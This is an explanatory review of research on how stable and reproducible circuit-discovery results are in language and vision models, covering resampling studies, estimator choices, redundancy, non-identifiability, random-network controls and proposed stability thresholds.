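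Goodfire's tests measure something different from these comparisons. A neuron can have a clear description even if a behaviour depends on thousands of such neurons. To show that using neurons reduces the computation needed for circuit discovery without making circuits less readable, researchers would need to compare neuron and feature circuits on the same recent model, at equal faithfulness, and count the computation used to train the dictionary.

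## How much do circuits vary when the data or the settings change?

A researcher finds a circuit with one sample of prompts and one set of settings. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search many times to measure how much the result depends on the prompts and the settings. They used three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement) and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

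### How much one edge's effect varies

The team first measured single edges in GPT-2 small, patching every edge exactly on each IOI and Greater-Than prompt. This took too much computation to repeat in the larger models. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 might have an effect of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.15 on another. Because the patching was exact, this variation comes from the model, which relies on the edge more for some prompts than for others.

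EAP adds errors that also differ from prompt to prompt. Its scores were generally smaller than the exact scores but varied more relative to their size, and their standard deviation often exceeded their mean.

Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. The typical error of an average over n prompts is

standard error = standard deviation / √n

Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and their scores vary independently. The chance that a sample of prompts ranks them in the wrong order is:

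| Standard deviation of each score | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, about half the mean | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.10, about equal to the mean | 24% | 1% |

If the standard deviation doubles, a researcher needs four times as many prompts for the same precision. If the two edges' scores were ten times closer together, the researcher would need 100 times as many prompts to tell them apart. A model with tens of thousands of edges probably has some scores this close together near the threshold.

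### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux's team tested how this affects whole circuits by running EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets for each task. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
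| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The three averages don't cover the same tasks, because the team considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is less impressive than it looks, because its circuit for that task had only one edge with the standard settings.

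The overlap also varied widely between pairs. For IOI in the ordinary Llama model, the bootstrap overlap averaged 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.33. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters. This could mean several distinct circuits fit the data, or only that a few borderline edges kept entering and leaving the circuit.

The team concludes that circuits are less stable in larger models, but the evidence for this is weak. These figures allow a useful comparison only on IOI, because the published tables have no Greater-Than result for GPT-2 small. The gap on IOI is large under bootstrap, but on fresh datasets the ordinary Llama model is almost as stable as GPT-2 small (0.86 against 0.88).

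### Why bootstrap circuits agree less

The lower agreement between bootstrap circuits in the table probably comes from some difference between the datasets other than resampling, such as their size or content. An edge's average should differ between two bootstrap datasets by about as much as it does between two fresh datasets of the same size, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. A bootstrap dataset does leave out about 37% of the original prompts and repeat others, so it estimates an edge's true average only about as well as half as many fresh prompts would, but this doesn't explain the lower agreement.

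Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. On IOI in Llama Instruct, it averaged 0.69 under bootstrap and 0.22 on fresh datasets. The team takes the higher errors under bootstrap as a sign that circuits do not generalise well to small changes in the data. However, EAP-IG also had an error of 0.69 on this task when the team ran it on fixed data to compare settings, so resampling doesn't seem to have made these circuits worse.

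### Changing the settings

The team then kept the data fixed and changed the estimator, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement value. They compared each of the seven resulting circuits with the most typical one, which they call the median circuit. The table shows the results for Llama Instruct. The numbers of shared edges follow from the published sizes and Jaccard indices. Unless otherwise noted, the method adds up the scores and patches in corrupted values.

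| Configuration | Greater-Than: edges (shared) | Jaccard | IOI: edges (shared) | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 23 (15) | 0.42 | 3 (2) | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG | 16 (16) | 0.57 | 7 (2) | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, median score | 10 (3) | 0.09 | 6 (6) | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, mean values | 28 (28) | 1.00 | 7 (2) | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, mean values for each position | 33 (14) | 0.30 | 6 (6) | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | 17 (4) | 0.10 | 12 (2) | 0.13 |
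| Gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts only | 16 (13) | 0.42 | 9 (1) | 0.07 |

On Greater-Than, ordinary EAP-IG found 16 edges, all in the median circuit. When it used the median score instead of the sum, it found 10 edges, only 3 of them in that circuit. On IOI, the gradient methods in the last two rows share only one or two edges with the median circuit.

Agreement circuits in the same model were more stable, with indices from 0.53 to 1. In GPT-2 small, using the median score or mean values did not change the 20-edge IOI circuit, but blending activations gave a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with it.

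The team also varied the resampling and all the settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any of them, but the circuits differed in which of those edges they included. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only four appeared in more than 80%.

In the last experiment, the team corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. The amplitude partly determines what question the experiment tests, while the random draw is a nuisance setting. A researcher who uses one draw at one amplitude can't see the effect of either.

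### What such small circuits can show

For these two tasks, the circuits in the settings table have between 3 and 33 edges, so a few edges can change the Jaccard index a lot. The nine-edge and six-edge IOI circuits share one of their 14 distinct edges, so their index is 1/14, or 0.07. If they shared two more, it would be 3/12, or 0.25.

Differences in circuit size also limit the Jaccard index. A ten-edge circuit can't score above 10 / 28, or 0.36, against a 28-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all ten edges. In an extreme case, on IOI with the ordinary Llama model, one method returned 448 edges, including all seven in the median circuit, and scored 7 / 448, or 0.016. The score is this low because the circuits differ in how many edges they keep, not in which edges matter most.

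A more serious problem is that most of these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The IOI circuits in Llama Instruct give a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. They contain at most 12 of about 387,000 edges, while Hanna's team looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. The five IOI circuits tested with corrupted values all have an error of 0.69, although several have few edges in common. They may be too small to affect the output much, in which case their error comes mostly from ablating the rest of the model. The Greater-Than circuits have lower errors, but the five tested with corrupted values also all have the same error, 0.20.

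The overlaps near 0.1 therefore show that the settings can determine which edges a method ranks at the very top, but not that two successful explanations of the model contradict each other. The finding that exact edge effects vary between prompts also holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on circuit size, though it holds only for GPT-2 small.

The Jaccard index needs a baseline. Senthil Kumar repeated the *Circuit Condensation* procedure with three random seeds and compared how much the resulting circuits overlapped to how much random circuits of the same sizes did. Containment, another measure of overlap, is the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one.

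| Task | Jaccard | Compared with chance | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.53 | 205 times | 0.93 |
| Agreement | 0.68 | 59 times | 0.89 |
| Induction | 0.83 | 243 times | 0.95 |
| Docstring | 0.76 | 45 times | 0.94 |

On IOI, the circuits differ by almost half according to the index, but most of this difference is in size, because the smaller circuit usually lies almost entirely inside the larger one.

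The index can also overstate agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from an ordinary transformer and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, both trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. The ten top-ranked heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. If a rule always picks the lower-numbered head, for example, two circuits can match just because their ties were broken the same way.

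The index also gives every edge equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the differences matter in use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of learned features to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When the data were resampled, the edges in Gemma-2-2B overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The method averages over many features, so replacing a few edges has little effect on the vector.

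### A comparison with larger circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides a separate test of the estimator, with circuits of less extreme size. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with relevance rules, to six tasks in five models. With each method, they kept the top 10% of a model's heads and MLPs for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then formed the task's circuit from the components kept for at least half of the prompts.

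EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Two random selections of 10% of the components would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but not by much. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56. The two methods tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLPs. Across the models, EAP-IG also selected more components from early layers than RelP did.

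Changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the method. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual prompt with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with RelP. These are shares of one circuit, so they can't be compared directly with a Jaccard index. When the study used single MLP neurons as units, the shares fell to 3.9% and 4.5%. A researcher can therefore get stable circuits by choosing coarse units, but the explanation will be less detailed.

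### Replacing integrated gradients with conductance

Wu and colleagues tried to make circuits more stable by improving the scores. Their method, CEAP, replaces the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with a quantity called conductance. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and measure the gradient at the start of each step. They weight the gradients differently:

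integrated gradients = (total change in the value / K) × sum of the gradients

conductance = sum over the steps of (gradient × change in the value during that step)

The first formula treats the value as if it changed by the same amount in every step, which is often untrue.

The paper gives a small example of how this can reverse a ranking. Two branches, A and B, each add their output to a total, and the input moves in three steps.

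| | Change in A's value | A's gradient | Change in B's value | B's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Step 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Step 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Branch A changes the total by 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.67, and branch B changes it by 1.00. Conductance gives exactly these scores. Integrated gradients gives A a score of 1.67 × 2/3 = 1.11 and B a score of 1.00, so it ranks the less important branch first. Most of A's movement happens in the second step, where it has no effect, but the formula spreads that movement over all three steps. (The paper prints both integrated-gradients scores three times too large, which doesn't change their order.)

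Wu's team prove that conductance always correctly orders branches whose outputs are added together, a property they call additive order preservation. If patching one branch changes the total more than patching another, the first branch gets the larger absolute score. This works because multiplying the gradient by a small movement gives the resulting change in the total, and these changes add up to the branch's whole effect. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum, but later components transform it non-linearly, so the proof does not guarantee the right order for a whole model.

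To test stability, the team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They used IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. They analysed each sentence template separately because different templates tend to give different circuits. Across models, tasks and circuit sizes, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The appendix graphs these results but gives no average gain.

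In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. The researchers suggest that these mixed results arise because activations follow a different path in a faithfulness test than they do during scoring. Both methods score edges while the whole model moves smoothly from one prompt to the other, but the test fixes most edges at their corrupted values.

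The theorem doesn't explain the gain in stability either, because it concerns whether the ranking is correct, not whether it is reproducible. Wu and colleagues describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP, which would account for the gain, but the experiments don't test this explanation separately. Wu and colleagues also ran both methods with 200 steps, whereas Hanna's team recommends five for EAP-IG. CEAP may behave differently with five steps, because each gradient would represent a much longer stretch of the path.

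### Stability and sample size in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, measured how circuit stability changes with the amount of data. They studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, and looked for the circuit that recognises each of ten kinds of object, such as a church or a golf ball. They made corrupted images by cutting out the object and filling in the background with another model. Their search method, adapted from ACDC, patches edges exactly, so the results also show whether circuits vary even without gradient errors.

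For each class, the search was run on 20 different samples at each of five sizes: 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images. The average Jaccard index rose with every increase in sample size. With 128 images, circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8. A stable core of 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the searches.

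Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to redundancy and to small early differences that grow during the search. Stability was still rising at 128 images, so some of the disagreement was probably sampling error, and larger samples would show how much.

### What more data can and cannot fix

More prompts make each edge's average score more accurate, so two samples from the same source rank the edges more similarly. This can remove the disagreement between bootstrap datasets, as long as no edges are exactly tied at the threshold. The error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so the edges closest to the threshold take the most data to settle. Estimators whose scores vary less from prompt to prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed.

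More data doesn't make two different estimators agree, because each method's average converges to its own value, which includes that method's systematic errors. EAP-IG and RelP had 1,000 prompts for each task and still overlapped by only 0.23. The mean and the median can also differ however many prompts a researcher uses, as can results from replacement values that remove different information. Larger samples would make these disagreements clearer by reducing sampling noise.

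More data doesn't make an edge equally important on every prompt. In GPT-2 small, an edge whose exact effect averages 0.10 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has the same spread after a million prompts as after a hundred. The extra prompts only make the estimate of the average more precise, and that average may describe few individual prompts well.

If a model has two redundant sets of edges that do the same job almost equally well, a search on small samples may select one set on some runs and the other on the rest. With enough data, a search with fixed settings would select the same set every time. The Jaccard index between circuits from different runs would then reach 1, but the circuit would still leave out the other set.

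## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

When two searches return different edges, the model may really process the two sets of inputs in different ways. But the search may also be noisy and return a different approximation of one mechanism each time. A third possibility is that several sets of edges describe the model equally well, so the usual tests can't single one out. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The three explanations make different predictions:

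| | Noise around one mechanism | Several mechanisms | Non-identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches on one kind of input | disagree | mostly agree | may disagree |
| Searches on different kinds of input | disagree about as much | disagree much more | may disagree |
| More prompts | remove the disagreement | make it clearer | may settle on one set, but other settings still give another |
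| Testing a circuit on the other kind of input | it works | it fails | it works |

More than one explanation can be true at once. Low overlap between two circuits is consistent with all three, so a researcher also has to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

### The case for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single band, defined by how often words occur in the model's training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. The team ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models (a family of open language models). This produced 75 circuits and took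 about 736 GPU-hours.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. The paper calls this mismatch phantom specialization, in which comparing edges alone would suggest that the models treat rare and common words differently.

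To test the differing edges directly, the team started with the edges that all five conditions share and added edges specific to one band. They divided the average gain in accuracy on the other bands by the gain on that band. This ratio, called transfer efficiency, was 81% in the smallest model and 93–97% in the others. It changed little at neighbouring thresholds, although circuit size changed a lot.

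The gains in this test equal the whole gap between the shared edges and the complete circuit, so the added edges seem to have included many that are common to several bands. This makes the ratio weaker evidence about edges unique to one band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, so the unique edges are hardly needed. Most of the unique edges also look like noise, since about 90% of them appeared in only one of the three searches for their band.

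Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. This is compatible with a single mechanism that some circuits capture more fully than others, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

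Transfer efficiency also depends on the choice of ablation. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 97% to 66% when mean values replaced corrupted ones, although the advantage on a circuit's own band was not statistically significant.

In another experiment, which did not use the circuits, the team took the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the results were almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best late in the model (after layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example), when the model may already have computed the answer. The result therefore shows that the models store answers in the same form for all bands, but it does not show that they compute them in the same way.

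### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

A method that never finds specialization would also have produced these results, so the team built a case where they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. In six of the models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs.

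The same procedure then separated the two mechanisms. Circuits for the same cue had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different cues. Edges specific to one cue did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was −0.06). This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, though two mechanisms in a large pretrained model may not divide as neatly between heads and MLPs.

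The result also depends on which edges the test keeps. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%. Almost any circuit that contains the right nodes will appear to work under this test, so the test can't show whether the selected edges are enough.

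The main result also held for subject–verb agreement, on a smaller set of tests. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band. But circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was now better from common words to rare ones than from rare to common.

### The case for several mechanisms

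Wu and colleagues varied the form of the sentence instead of its words. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and searched for a circuit on each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise can't easily explain this pattern, because it would also have made circuits within a group differ. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and for other tasks.

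They also describe two prompts where exchanging the circuits gave very different results. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. The table shows the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
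| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second prompt's circuit recovers most of the behaviour on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit makes the model prefer the wrong verb on the second prompt. Someone who edited the model using the first prompt's circuit could therefore cause the opposite of the intended effect on other sentences. This is one pair, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

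Wu's team conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They see it as a weakness of current models that they use separate circuits, since a person could handle all the templates with one rule.

The templates differ in more than wording, however. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with a noun near the start, so attention must carry the noun's number forward. In "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with the last word, which is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. The corrupted prompts change the early noun in the first case and the last word in the second. Some of the separation may therefore come from where the relevant information is, and a model with one general rule for agreement could still need different edges to apply it.

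### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

Training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero makes its circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues asked whether this training also makes the model use one circuit for all templates. They tested published sparse models on two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and telling whether a colon should immediately follow a keyword (it should after "else", but "elif" needs a condition first). Every circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates.

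| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer weights had more overlap, but on the quotation-mark task even the sparsest had less overlap than the ordinary model. Overlap between the two tasks also rose, by about as much as overlap between the quotation-mark templates. The sparser models may therefore be reusing the same few components for everything rather than merging several procedures into one.

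The table also shows that templates don't always have separate circuits. Two random sets, each with 5.2% of the edges, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03, so these circuits overlap at least ten times as much as expected by chance. The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small is an extreme case.

### Do the two papers disagree?

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | how common the words are | the form of the sentence |
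| Main tasks | copying, subject–verb agreement | subject–verb agreement, IOI, Greater-Than |
| Search method | ACDC | CEAP, a gradient method |
| Each circuit comes from | about 1,000 prompts | one prompt |
| Lowest reported overlap | 0.37 on average | almost zero |
| Tests on other inputs | every pair of conditions | one pair of prompts |

Their findings are compatible, because a model could use one mechanism for both rare and common words in the same sentence form, and another when the form changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closest to a shared experiment by testing Pythia-160M on a version of the copying task without the ten extra words. Circuits for the short and long versions had a Jaccard index of 0.54, and transfer efficiency was 97%. However, shortening a list of random words is a much smaller change than moving the subject of a sentence.

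The papers disagree about what low overlap proves. Wu and colleagues treat separate groups of edges as evidence of separate algorithms, an inference that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against. To settle the question for templates, researchers would have to test each group's circuits on the other group's sentences, many times and in both directions. They would also have to match circuit size, since a larger circuit can transfer better just because it contains more of the model.

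Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased datasets agreed about as well as circuits from fresh ones. This can be consistent with the template groups, because they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates. Suppose half of the prompts rely on edge A, with a score of 0.8, and the other half on edge B, with a score of 0.6, and each edge scores zero on the other half. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so a threshold of 0.2 selects both edges for any dataset with the same mix, even though no prompt relies on both. They also did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement task, which has the clearest groups.

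### When several circuits fit equally well

Suppose a model contains ten pairs of redundant edges, and the behaviour needs at least one edge from each pair. A minimal circuit contains one edge per pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits, all fully faithful and the same size. Two chosen at random would share five of their ten edges on average. That is five shared edges out of 15 distinct ones, a Jaccard index of 0.33. A researcher who found two of these circuits might conclude that the model has two mechanisms.

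Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every possible explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network, and each strategy gave many valid answers. One network could contain several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

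Several algorithms can compute the same function. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the right output for every input, so only the network's internal values could provide evidence for one over the other. In these networks, even that evidence often fitted more than one algorithm.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the problem more generally. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the model, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The problem is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher chooses to ignore. For circuits, the explanations are subgraphs, and the usual question is what the model outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated.

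If two circuits do equally well on a test, running it on more prompts doesn't help choose between them, but adding a different test can. For example, the completeness test described earlier rules out a circuit that contains only one of two redundant heads. Requiring the smallest circuit would instead rule out the circuit with both heads.

It is less clear how much of the variation in real language models has this cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes between equally good descriptions of a model and redundant pathways in the model, and finds direct evidence only for equally good descriptions. A model with one pathway can have several adequate descriptions if each leaves out a different unimportant edge. To show that the pathways are separate, researchers would have to disable several circuits one at a time and together, as they have done with backup heads.

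### Stable edges or stable effects

Some uses of a circuit do not depend on which edges it contains. For example, *CircuitSteer* produced nearly the same steering vectors from resampled data, and their effect on the model's behaviour stayed the same, even though many of the circuit's edges changed.

The method links features in different layers if they are active on the same inputs and point in similar directions, then keeps the 30 edges most specific to the target behaviour. For each layer, it averages the directions of the features in those edges. If all the directions were at right angles to each other, two averages over equally many features would have a cosine similarity equal to the share of features they have in common. The measured edge overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77 would correspond to similarities of about 0.73 to 0.87. The measured similarities were higher (0.90 to 0.97), probably because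 different edges can connect the same features and because the replacement features point in similar directions. The vectors are therefore stable partly because of how the method builds them, and their stability doesn't show that the mechanism was the same each time.

For steering, this doesn't matter as long as the vector works. It also doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants a small subgraph that performs a task, since any of the 1,024 circuits in the example would do. An auditor who reports that a particular head contributes to a dangerous behaviour needs that head to keep appearing when the search is repeated. An explanation also needs stable components, or at least a list of the alternatives. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs a complete set of edges, because repeated searches can agree and still all miss the same backup.

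### Circuits in networks that can't do the task

The circuit may also not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it involved many statistical tests without a correction for their number.

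The paper gives a similar example from a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicted whether the reviews were positive with better than trivial accuracy. This is possible because the activations retain information about the words, from which the classifier can learn to recognize positive reviews. The experiment doesn't involve circuits, but the paper cites the work on small networks, where exhaustive searches also found incompatible explanations for random networks.

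High faithfulness is weak evidence that a model has a mechanism for the task, because faithfulness compares the circuit with the model and not with the task. Suppose a random network happens to favour the right name in indirect object identification (IOI) by a logit difference of 0.05, and the difference is 0 on corrupted prompts. A circuit with a difference of 0.045 would be 90% faithful. It might describe that network correctly, but the network has no mechanism for identifying indirect objects. A top-k rule makes the problem worse, since it returns k edges from any network.

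Researchers can test a circuit search by running it on a network that can't contain the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues did this when they introduced ACDC, using networks with reset weights. Resetting only some of the layers is a narrower test, which shows whether the result depends on what those layers learned.

Comparing a circuit with random edges from the same trained model is an easier test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every copying circuit beat 100 random edge sets of the same size. But the random sets did not have to form connected paths from input to output, so most probably had little chance of working. The ablation result is stronger evidence, because removing a circuit's edges reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero.

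*CircuitSteer* shows why a random control is useful even when an intervention works. In one test, the team replaced the trained feature dictionary with a random one. The random version gave no usable result on sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) in Gemma-2-2B or on either task in a Llama model, so the learned features clearly mattered in those cases. But on toxic text in Gemma-2-2B, the random version lowered the toxicity score by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. The evaluation used only 50 toxic prompts, so a difference that small could easily be noise.

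## What would a robust circuit claim require, and what would it cost?

A circuit may change with the sample of prompts or with an arbitrary setting, work only on the prompts used to find it, or do no better than a random set of edges. Each of these failures needs its own test, because passing one test is little evidence of passing the others.

| Requirement | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
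| Stable across samples of prompts | repeat the search on resampled prompts | average overlap, and how often each edge appears |
| Stable under nuisance settings, which should not affect the result | change the random seed, the number of integration steps or the order of the search | the same |
| Stated dependence on settings that define the question | repeat the search with other replacement values, corrupted prompts and metrics | which edges appear under which settings |
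| Faithful on new prompts | test on prompts that played no part in the search, including difficult ones | average, spread and worst cases |
| Better than a null | compare with random circuits of the same size, and with a network that can't do the task | the size of the difference |

If the circuit changes with a setting that defines the question, the claim can still be valid, but the researcher has to state which question the published circuit answers.

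New prompts matter because a researcher who picks the best of several circuits on one dataset will overestimate how good it is. If a circuit passes on all of 300 randomly drawn new prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But it could still fail on kinds of prompts that the sample doesn't include. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the manually identified IOI circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. So researchers also need to search for failures, for example by varying the sentence template and inspecting the lowest-scoring prompts.

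A claim that two circuits do not differ also needs to state the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. In the word-frequency study, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed smaller ones.

### The 0.8 guideline

Méloux and colleagues recommend running a new circuit search on each of at least 100 bootstrap resamples, then reporting the average Jaccard index between the circuits and how much the circuits' error varies. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is at least 0.8, and warning readers when it is lower. They describe this threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, vary the intervention, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

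Few of the team's own circuits would pass. Of the eight task–model combinations in the bootstrap results above, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached 0.8, and its circuit had a single edge.

The guideline also demands different things of small and large circuits. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 if they share about 89% of their edges. For a graph of 32,491 edges, that works out as follows:

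| Edges in each circuit | Edges that may differ | Index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.18 |
| 29,000 | 3,222 | 0.81 |

A ten-edge circuit fails if two borderline edges change, because two circuits that share eight of their ten edges have an index of 0.67. A circuit of 10,000 edges can pass even if more than a thousand of its edges change, and those could include every edge of several important heads. A method that keeps 29,000 edges chosen at random can also pass.

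Correcting for chance solves the last problem:

corrected index = (index − chance) / (1 − chance)

After the correction, an index of 0.8 stays at 0.80 for circuits of ten edges, falls to 0.76 for 10,000, and drops just below zero for 29,000. But the correction still treats important and trivial edges alike. Méloux's team acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core inside a changing circuit. One such measure takes each edge's score in both circuits, counting it as zero where the edge is absent, and divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones. For the six invented edges in the section on thresholds, the two circuits had an ordinary index of 0.33. Their weighted index is higher, at 1.50 / 1.92, or 0.78, because the two strong edges are in both circuits.

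For most purposes, a list of how often each edge appears is more useful than any single average. Méloux and colleagues propose treating the bootstrapped circuits as a rough probability distribution over possible circuits. If an edge truly appears in 80% of searches, the standard error of its estimated frequency is 4 percentage points with 100 resamples and 13 with ten.

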